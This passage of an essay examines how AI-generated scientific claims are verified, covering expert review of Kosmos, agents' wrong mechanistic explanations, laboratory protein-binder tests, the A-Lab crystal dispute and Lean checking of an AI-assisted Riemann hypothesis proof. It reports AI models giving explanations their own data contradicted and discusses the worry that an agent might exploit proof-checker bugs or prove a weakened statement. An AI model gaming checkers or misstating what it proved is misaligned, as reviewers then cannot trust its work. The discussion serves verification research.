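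Nobody has built any of the detectors, whereas a laboratory can make and test a designed protein. A smaller design from Krenn's group has passed an experimental test. In 2021 the group began using a program, PyTheus, to plan tabletop experiments with light. It proposed a new way to entangle two particles that had never interacted, so that measuring one would immediately tell physicists something about the other. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design should work, and in December 2024 a team in China reported building it successfully. Krenn was one of the people best qualified to judge the claim, and he would have rejected it if he had relied on his first impression.

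According to Krenn and colleagues, this kind of search needs a very large number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. The simulator's speed is the easiest of these to improve. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to do much of the slow simulator's work, then verify its proposals with the simulator. Reliability is harder to improve because physicists can simulate only effects whose laws they know, so a claim about a wholly new phenomenon would fail this condition.

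### Supported, refuted or unsure

Many scientific claims have no simulator to score them, so somebody has to check them one at a time. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that takes a dataset and a research question, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four reports. In an average run, the system reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, far more than a reviewer could go through.

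The researchers drew 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists with relevant expertise to check them. They were to mark a statement "supported" if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and "refuted" if they got a different result. The scientists could not see the code or papers Kosmos had relied on, which made their checks more independent. The results depended heavily on the type of statement. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

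| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

With only nineteen interpretations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the pattern is plausible, because anyone with the data can repeat a calculation, but interpreting the result requires knowledge of the field. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically important ones.

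The scientists could at first also answer "unsure". The researchers then checked whether each such answer came from the expert being unable to do the analysis or from the statement being unclear or incomplete. If the statement was at fault, they clarified it or added information, and the expert had to choose between supported and refuted. The methods section does not describe what happened when the expert could not do the analysis. The final percentages account for all 102 statements, so no "unsure" answers remained.

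Clarifying a badly worded statement is reasonable when the aim is to measure accuracy, but it removes the record of how often a qualified person could not tell whether the statement was right. For claims outside expertise, that is the most important information. If experts have to give a verdict on every claim, a system that made eight right claims and two that no one can check may get the same score as one that made eight right claims and two wrong ones.

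Each of Kosmos's discoveries rests on about 25 claims, so at 79% accuracy a typical discovery would contain about five errors, and a reader would not know which claims were wrong. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, and that experts need a great deal of time to find the valuable results.

They also tested Kosmos on questions whose answers other scientists had found but not yet published, which resembles Carlsmith's proposal to hold back recent results in string theory. One dataset came from a study of how cooling protects the brains of mice. Kosmos reached the same main conclusion as the original team, that cooled brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. It also claimed to have ruled out new production. The researchers pointed out that the data could not show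 this, because the data gave the amount of each substance at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Kosmos's calculation was sound, but the researchers noticed that its interpretation was too strong because they knew what kind of measurement the question required.

For two other discoveries, the researchers had Kosmos's data-analysis agent test the claim on the original data, and all five runs supported it in both cases. Agreement among runs of one agent, each told the claim, is weak evidence for the same reason that agreement among copies of one model is. The researchers also had the agent test the claims on data from other groups. Nearly all of those runs supported the claims, which is better evidence.

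### Testing a rule in a neighbouring regime

A system's interpretation may be wrong even when its result is right. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this in a simulation of a light sensor buried in ice. Muons and electrons produce flashes of light as they pass, and the AI agent had to find a way to tell them apart using the light's arrival times.

One way to tell a muon from an electron is to measure the share of photons, or particles of light, that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line and produces a sharp early flash, followed by a few later photons. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds. Ten metres from the sensor, 37% of a muon's photons arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with 17% of an electron's.

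Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times with different amounts of help. In three of the five attempts without hints, it measured a different share, that of photons arriving in the first fifth or quarter of each event's total duration. This share separated the particles well at ten metres, at 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. Claude explained that the electron's compact shower produced a sharper early flash, but the reverse is true. Electrons had produced about eight times as many photons, so a rare late one was more likely to stretch the event's duration and push most of the others into its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons, the difference disappeared.

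In four of 20 attempts, Claude defended a correct result with an explanation that its own data contradicted. Two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same in three of eight attempts. In five of Claude's attempts, Eulig gave it a false hint about which particle had the sharper flash, and Claude rejected the hint each time after looking at the data. In one of those five, it still made this mistake, claiming that a muon's light is spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds when its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at ten metres.

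In four of the seven cases, the agent had stated a general rule that failed at another distance. Eulig proposes a check for such rules that requires no knowledge of the right answer:

1. Write down the agent's explanation of why its method works.
2. Work out what the explanation predicts in a neighbouring regime, meaning similar conditions that the agent did not use to support it. The prediction should say which of two quantities will be larger.
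3. Find data for those conditions, or run the simulation once more.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

In one attempt, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that an electron's light is always more spread out in time than a muon's, because the shower broadens it. But the model's own data showed the opposite at 20 and 25 metres. A reviewer who knew nothing about particle showers could have found the contradiction by comparing two columns of numbers.

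The check caught the four general rules. To catch the other three cases, Eulig had to recalculate the results using the measure already known to work. This is possible when the work repeats established physics, but nobody would know which measure to use for a claim that no available expert could judge.

The evidence for the check is limited. Eulig devised it after identifying the seven cases, so catching them does not show how many similar cases it would catch in new work. One person classified all the attempts, which came from a single simulation. The check also needs trustworthy data from the neighbouring regime, which a laboratory or simulator may not be able to supply for a new phenomenon.

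Eulig also stresses that the check can refute an explanation but cannot confirm one, because a wrong explanation may predict correctly in every regime tested. The result depends heavily on which neighbouring case the reviewer picks. The one-to-one rule for salt, for example, held under pressure until researchers added extra chlorine.

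## Laboratory tests of machine designs

When no reviewer can judge a machine's design on paper, a laboratory can sometimes settle the claim by making the design and testing whether it works. This went smoothly in 2026 for proteins designed by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but badly in 2023 for a robotic laboratory that made crystals. The journal that published the crystal work took more than two years to correct the record.

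### Proteins that stick to a target

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. A protein that does this is called a *binder*, and designing one for a new target protein has usually taken a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed small binders for 15 targets. The models ran publicly available protein-design programs in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, and after the initial prompt people did little except approve access requests and keep the computers running. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. About 27% of them (354) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. Anthropic puts the typical rate for such work at 10% to 15%.

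Adaptyv makes DNA that encodes each design, then adds the machinery that cells use to build proteins. This produced the protein for 95% of the designs. The laboratory then measures binding by surface plasmon resonance, fixing one protein to a thin metal film and passing a solution of the other over it. Molecules that attach change how the film reflects light, so the instrument can track binding as it happens. Adaptyv took each measurement at five concentrations of the target, in duplicate.

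The result is a number, *K*, the concentration at which the target occupies half of the binder molecules. At any concentration *c*,

share of binder molecules occupied = *c* / (*c* + *K*).

A smaller *K* means tighter binding. For RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, the best design in an earlier competition had a *K* of 25.7 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre), and Claude's best had 3.9. At a target concentration of 10 nanomolar, 28% of the competition design's molecules would be bound to the target, compared with 72% of Claude's.

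A laboratory can measure whether a design binds its target without anyone knowing why it works. Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, while the generally more capable Mythos Preview found none, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Adaptyv tested the designs without knowing which model had produced each one. This guards against bias in the comparison between the models, but not in the overall count, because every design came from Claude.

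In the earlier model of a reviewer, approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *h*/*f*, the approval rate for true claims divided by the rate for false ones. An assay can replace the reviewer in this model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it detects 95% of real binders and wrongly identifies 2% of non-binders as binders. A positive result would then raise the probability that a design is a binder from 10% to 84%. A reviewer's ratio tends towards one as claims become less familiar, but the assay's ratio need not change when a design is unfamiliar.

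The assay still requires people who know how it can go wrong. Anthropic dropped one of its 16 targets, the mature form of a protein called GDF-8, because its molecules clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately. For another target, maltose-binding protein, the laboratories confirmed none of 90 designs, but one gave a weak, reproducible signal, and someone had to decide that this was not a hit. These decisions required knowledge of the instrument and the targets, which the laboratories had, but not of Claude's reasoning.

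### OpenAI's binders

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported a similar test in November 2026. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 small binders that OpenAI's partner Onava tested, or 10.9%, showed evidence of binding. All five targets had at least one hit. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), counts 18 hits for one target, the immune protein IL-17A, and only one for another, TrkA.

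Anthropic had Claude operate specialist design programs, while OpenAI had GPT-6.2 work out the shapes of the proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. Specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The article adds that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist program, reported a 19% success rate. Four of OpenAI's five targets were also among Anthropic's, but the designs were selected differently and tested in different laboratories, so the gap between 27% and 11% is weak evidence about which model designs proteins better.

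In a second experiment, OpenAI's models rewrote the sequences of the binding loops in six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. This higher rate of 70% is unsurprising because the models started from antibodies that already worked.

### What a hit leaves open

Adaptyv wants a binder to stick to one target and nothing else, but a hit shows only that a protein sticks to the target, so a protein that stuck to everything could also pass. A model trained on hits alone might learn to design such proteins.

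A hit also does not show how the binder works, because the instrument measures how tightly two proteins hold together, not where they touch or whether the binder blocks the target's function. Anthropic describes a tight binder as only the first step towards a drug, and small binders of this kind are not a standard form of medicine. Adaptyv lists the later steps, which include testing whether the protein stays stable, can be manufactured reliably, has the intended effect in living cells and is safe in the body. Each step needs its own experiment and is harder than the one before.

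Li (2026) proposes in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that researchers state both the claim their evidence supports and the nearest stronger claim it doesn't support. For one of these proteins, the first might be "attaches to TNFα in this assay" and the second "reduces inflammation". The rule is useful when nobody understands a design, because otherwise a successful test can make an explanation it didn't test seem more credible.

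### A robotic laboratory for new crystals

In November 2023 a team led from Berkeley, California, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products. The original abstract, which QxMD reproduces, reported "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets" in 17 days. Other researchers had calculated that these compounds should be stable or nearly so.

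The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced layers. X-rays that reflect from successive layers reinforce one another only when

*n*λ = 2*d* sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, *d* the distance between layers, θ the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* a whole number. A powder contains grains pointing in every direction, so one scan gives a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights on which atoms the layers contain.

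Working out a crystal's structure from its diffraction peaks is harder than calculating the peaks from a known structure. In Rietveld refinement, the usual method, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it would produce, and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The method can show how well the proposed structure fits, but not whether a structure that nobody proposed would fit better.

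*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab automated this work. A neural network trained on simulated patterns of the predicted target and of known compounds with related ingredients estimated what each powder contained. A second program checked the estimate by refinement. The A-Lab kept trying new recipes until the target made up more than half of the product or the recipes ran out.

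### How critics read the same measurements

Robert Palgrave, the London chemist who had doubted a GNoME prediction, objected soon after publication. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a full reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 compounds, the 41 already mentioned and two that the Berkeley team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new.

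Critics of the A-Lab paper looked most closely at 36 samples it had classed as full successes. In 18, the calculated diffraction pattern fitted the measurements too badly to serve as evidence. In 24, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the metals occupied separate positions. Cheetham and Seshadri found the same problem in GNoME's predictions. Some samples had more than one problem, and only one of the 36 had none.

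The oxide Mg3NiO4 is the clearest example. In the predicted crystal, layers containing equal numbers of magnesium and nickel atoms alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. Matching layers lie 4.2 ångströms apart, so X-rays of the usual wavelength, 1.54 ångströms, should produce a peak where sin θ = 1.54/(2 × 4.2). The beam turns through 2θ, or about 21.1 degrees. If the metals mix at random, all the layers are alike on average, and reflections from the layers in between cancel this peak.

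The measured pattern had no peak there. The crystal's repeating block was 4.203 ångströms wide, about a quarter of the way from pure magnesium oxide, at 4.214, to pure nickel oxide, at 4.172. This matches the recipe, in which a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The product therefore had the intended composition, but it was an ordinary mixture of two oxides that chemists had studied for years.

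X-rays could not show whether a compound of lead, tin and antimony was ordered or disordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 electrons to antimony's 51, so the ordered and disordered crystals produce almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measurements with a known disordered compound and some tin oxide, and argued that chemists should prefer known substances when these are enough to explain the data. This rule is sensible in a field with hundreds of thousands of recorded compounds, but it will also count against a real discovery whenever the new compound's pattern resembles that of a known one.

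Their reanalysis used measurements reconstructed from published graphs because they had no access to the raw data. They did not claim that their own fits were definitive.

### What the correction changed

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied online in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he presented more data in support of the compounds and agreed that a person could do a better refinement. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new data supported the claim that the compounds contained the right ingredients. Those data do not resolve the main objection, because an ordered crystal and a disordered one can contain the same ingredients.

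The journal published a correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*.

| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attempted | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Targets not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one target, the oxide of zinc, chromium and iron mentioned earlier, because they had accidentally included it in the training data. They reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, and referees reviewed the work. In four cases, X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from known compounds. The team also removed the word "novel" from the original paper's title, saying that it had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science.

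Most of the critics' case is compatible with most of the corrected paper. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, and they now say that other chemists had already reported many of the same or closely related compositions. They can therefore count a sample as a success even if critics consider it a known material. The two sides still seem to disagree about how strongly the X-ray data support some identifications. This may be partly because the critics judged the published fits, whereas the corrected count relies on new fits made by hand.

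### Where interpretation entered

The A-Lab had also set a yes-or-no rule in advance, that the target should make up more than half of the product. But a program first had to identify what was in the powder, and this relied on the same knowledge of crystals that was in dispute. Adaptyv's task was simpler because the laboratory had put the two proteins together itself and only had to measure how tightly they bound.

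A simple test that works for one kind of compound may need expert interpretation for another. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that changing the composition of a molecular compound usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, one element can replace another at random and leave the structure looking the same.

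A failed experiment is also ambiguous, because the predicted compound may be unstable or the recipe may be wrong. Only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their targets, and two more targets formed after people reground the powders and heated them further. In one case, every attempt to make a certain oxide of lanthanum and manganese yielded a simpler one, which the calculations rated as highly unstable even though chemists often make it. The calculations were evidently wrong, but the team could tell only because the simpler oxide was already known.

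### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, studied what happens when there is no known case to check against. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium cylinders had registered gravitational waves, which LIGO first detected in 2015. Other physicists built similar detectors, saw nothing and concluded that Weber was wrong. He argued that their detectors were not equivalent to his.

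Collins saw the dispute as circular. A good detector was one that gave the right result, and the right result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. Physicists needed a good detector to find that out. He called this the *experimenter's regress*, the same problem that made the polywater dispute hard to end. It did not arise for a gas laser he had also studied. Everyone agreed that a working one could vaporise concrete, so the builders knew when they had failed, even if they did not know why.

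Scientists can often avoid this circularity by testing a detector with a substitute signal. Weber's critics sent electrical pulses into their cylinders to show how sensitive they were, but this assumed that a real wave would affect the metal the same way. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin objected that physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's result and were not reasoning in a circle. For instance, Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and one in Rochester, New York, but the two groups had recorded their times differently, and the signals were actually about four hours apart. People could recognize this error without knowing what a gravitational wave looked like.

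The regress would be harder to escape for a machine's claim about a new phenomenon. Suppose that an AI system predicts a faint signal from a material in a state that nobody has observed, and a laboratory builds the instrument the system specifies. If the instrument registers nothing, the prediction may be wrong or the instrument too crude, and if it registers a signal, the cause may be the new state or a fault in the instrument. Adaptyv can test its instrument on a protein already known to bind, but there is no sample of the new state to test this one on.

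### Fixing a test before anyone understands the claim

People can fix a test in advance if the claim implies a reading that familiar explanations do not, on an instrument whose errors are known from other work. The test of Mg3NiO4 could have been fixed this way. Software can calculate the X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered crystals before anyone heats a powder, and the difference at 21.1 degrees would be obvious to someone who knew no solid-state chemistry. The same calculation for the compound of lead, tin and antimony would have shown in advance that X-rays could not be used to settle the question.

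Somebody still has to think of the familiar explanation, as physicists did when they suspected that quasicrystals were twinned crystals and that LK-99 contained an impurity. Leeman and colleagues criticise testing only for signs of the new material, and ask chemists to check for every known compound that could plausibly have formed. An AI system could list many of these compounds, but it might leave out the explanation that would expose its mistake.

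Some results can be checked with very little understanding. When Claude Opus 5 analysed a chemical sample for Anthropic, one of the instrument's files was in an undocumented format. Claude worked out a way to read it, then confirmed that its reading reproduced the totals the instrument had stored for all 2,664 scans, which a wrong reading would almost certainly have failed to do. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes an OpenAI system that ran more than 36,000 reactions in a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. The company could confirm the saving without explaining the recipe.

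Experiments cannot show that a compound is new, so researchers must still search the scientific record. They also cannot set a test in advance for an observation that nobody expected, such as an unexplained pattern that an AI system finds in old data. But they can use that observation to predict what a second laboratory should see, and write down the prediction before the second experiment begins.

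Even tests with clear results take time. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt the 381,000 crystals that GNoME listed as stable. According to Dairaghi, the A-Lab's group has since published a method that sends ambiguous X-ray patterns to a human expert. The method will help mostly with compounds that have known analogues.

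## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A program can check a mathematical proof that nobody understands, whereas a laboratory test of a machine's design still depends on people who know how the instrument can mislead them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code, and nobody had read it through. The next day, the communities that maintain the checking software announced that the proof was correct.

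Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because there are so many steps, a computer generally does the checking. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026 Anthropic generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

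### Four results from 2026

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number of pairs to grow only slightly faster than *n*, and the model found arrangements in which it grows faster than that. Nine mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. They included Timothy Gowers, Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site. Bloom had documented errors by OpenAI the previous October, so his approval was stronger evidence than that of a reviewer who always agreed with the company. According to a Xena blog post excerpted in skybrian-links' *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, there was no Lean version at first.

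In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal model had found the arguments for roughly $2,000 at list prices. People prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Reviewers could therefore read the papers while a program checked the Lean proofs.

In October OpenAI announced 377 more results, one of which concerned the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

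ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. The October result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is the weaker claim that no zero has a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1.

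According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorists who worked through that proof included Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relied on. Mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would need new concepts, but this one connected old ones that specialists already knew. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

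The November proof came without a paper. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it used and thought it wrong to publish an unreadable text. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version is about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke.

| Result | What OpenAI or Alpöge released | How people checked it |
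|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | A paper | Nine mathematicians read it |
| Ten results (August) | Papers and Lean proofs | Lean checked the formal versions, and reviewers read the papers to varying depths |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (October) | A paper | Number theorists reconstructed the argument |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | 17 million lines of Lean | Several programs checked every step |

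### What the kernel verifies

In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. Checking a proof involves four steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes the statement and the proof. Lean translates the proof into a long expression made up only of basic logical steps.
2. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out what that expression proves. It may use the rules of logic, a few axioms (starting assumptions that nobody proves) and results it has already accepted.
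3. The kernel compares the result with the statement and rejects the proof if they differ.
4. Lean can then list every axiom that the theorem depends on. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, but Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom, so it appears in the list.

Suppose someone wants to prove that every multiple of 4 is even. A multiple of 4 has the form 4*k*, which equals 2 × 2*k*, and an even number is by definition twice a whole number. The kernel would accept this proof. If the person had written 2 × 3*k* by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof even though the theorem is true, because 2 × 3*k* is 6*k*, not 4*k*. The kernel checks that the conclusion follows, which doesn't require any understanding of what multiples are used for.

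This makes submitting many drafts much less effective against the kernel than against a human reviewer. In the earlier calculation, 22 drafts were enough to make a human reviewer's approval nearly worthless. Extra drafts help against the kernel only if it has a bug that lets an invalid step through, but a system that found such a bug could use it repeatedly.

AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug to avoid the work of finding a proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

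Independent checkers could still share an error if Lean's logic were faulty. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. The proof assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Con-leche is a Lean program, so the guarantee is partly circular, but an error would now have to get past both the checker and its proof.

### Checking the Riemann proof in a day

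Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one by an AI system: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. It appeared on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have chosen the questions to suit the Riemann proof.

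*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the community's own account, answers yes to all four questions. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The checkers then read this export, which contains no running program, so malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with the checkers.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) details checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of which finished on the day of the announcement.

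| Checker | What sets it apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The standard program | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Separately written, in the language Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Part of a long project to prove a checker correct | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem | Accepted about 1.47 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes |
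| con-ron | Comes with the same kind of proof | Accepted the export, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one feature it used. An editor who saw only the exit code might have mistaken this for a rejection. Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem relied on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

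Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, as did Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo. Claude had also helped to write the proof, so neither check was fully independent of the proof's author. This matters less than it would for a review, because the verdicts came from fixed programs whose logs and input files other people could compare with their own.

### The statement check

No checker can tell whether the formal theorem means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Somebody who understands both has to compare them, which is the *statement check*. In this case it was short. The definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, takes any complex number *s* and makes three assumptions:

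- ζ(*s*) = 0.
- *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any whole number *n* from 0 upwards. This excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.
- *s* is not 1.

The conclusion is that the real part of *s* is 1/2. A reviewer needs some knowledge of Lean to see why the last assumption, that *s* is not 1, is there. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there and the definition excludes that point.

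The Lean and Mathlib communities report that unnamed experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted this definition. It was in Mathlib well before the proof, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The same project used its definitions to prove a classical theorem about prime numbers, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong.

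The checkers also had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem used this definition, since a library of 17 million lines could contain a different definition with the same name. Members of the community wrote a short file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem, and it matched. Sutherland also checked that the Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

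A mistaken statement can look right. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers, *n* is at least 3, and *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0. Lean would compile it without an error, but nobody could prove it. Mistakes that make a statement false therefore tend to be found when somebody tries to write the proof. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because an AI system could prove it easily and every checker would accept the proof.

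Some statements are much longer than the Riemann hypothesis. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passes the computer check, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the work under review.

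The theorem stated in the code can also be a different one from the paper's. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 results, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

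### An audit of the reviews

After the August release, reviewers read the ten papers, and a second team then asked what their reviews had established. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of individual chapters. They sorted the reviewers' findings into four categories:

- A *confirmed mathematical error* is a false statement, an invalid step or a counterexample that others can reproduce.
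- An *unresolved proof gap* is a necessary step whose justification is too thin for anyone to verify it independently.
- An *expository omission* is a missing calculation that a reader can supply without changing the claim.
- *Verification incomplete* means that the reviewer did not check deeply enough to say either way.

The last category shows where the checking stopped, which many reviews leave out. The Kosmos percentages, for instance, did not include an "unsure" option. Chapter 10 has an expository omission, since its paper calls an optimisation "direct" without showing the steps. For Chapter 8, on the largest volume that certain convex shapes can have, one reviewer recommended minor revision, and the other, who found several passages too compressed to verify, recommended major revision. The audit marks the chapter as incompletely verified and does not average the two opinions.

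The doubt about Chapter 8 concerns the written argument. The Lean proof of its main theorem has no gaps, so the formal theorem holds even if the paper skips steps. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish among the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. A program can check the Lean theorem, but people have to compare it with the other two.

The most instructive finding concerns Chapter 6, on games in which two players try to win many rounds at once. An early audit had found an apparent mistake in this condition:

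(1/(*n* − |*D*|)) × Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ, summing over the rounds *i* outside *D*.

Here W_D means that the players win every round in the set *D*, and W̄ᵢ, with a bar over the W, means that they lose round *i*. The condition therefore requires the average chance of losing one of the other rounds to be more than δ. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned losing into winning. If δ is 0.05 and the players lose each of the other rounds 1% of the time, the real condition fails, because 0.01 is less than 0.05, but the altered one holds, because 0.99 is greater.

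The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and a reviewer could have found a counterexample to that formula. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset paper, and recorded why. The Lean proof was a reason to check such an objection twice, although a paper can contain a mistake that its formal version avoids. A reviewer outside the field would have been unlikely to notice that the formula was the wrong way round.

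The audit found no confirmed error remaining in a main result, but Sienicki and Sienicki examined existing reviews and did not rederive the ten proofs. Three of the chapters had only one assessment, and the number of documents does not equal the number of independent reviewers. Sienicki and Sienicki were also partly judging their own work, since they wrote the revised audit of Chapter 6.

Later research provides a different kind of check. Chapter 7 is about the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. OpenAI's model showed that it is hard to find even an approximate answer within a factor of *n*^(1/400). A mathematician named Song then raised the factor to nearly *n*^(1/8). For *n* = 1,000, the factors are about 1.02 and 2.4. Any method that always came within a factor of 1.02 would also come within a factor of 2.4, so if the looser task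 is hard, the stricter one is too. Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's, provided that the two use the same definitions.

### Novelty and credit

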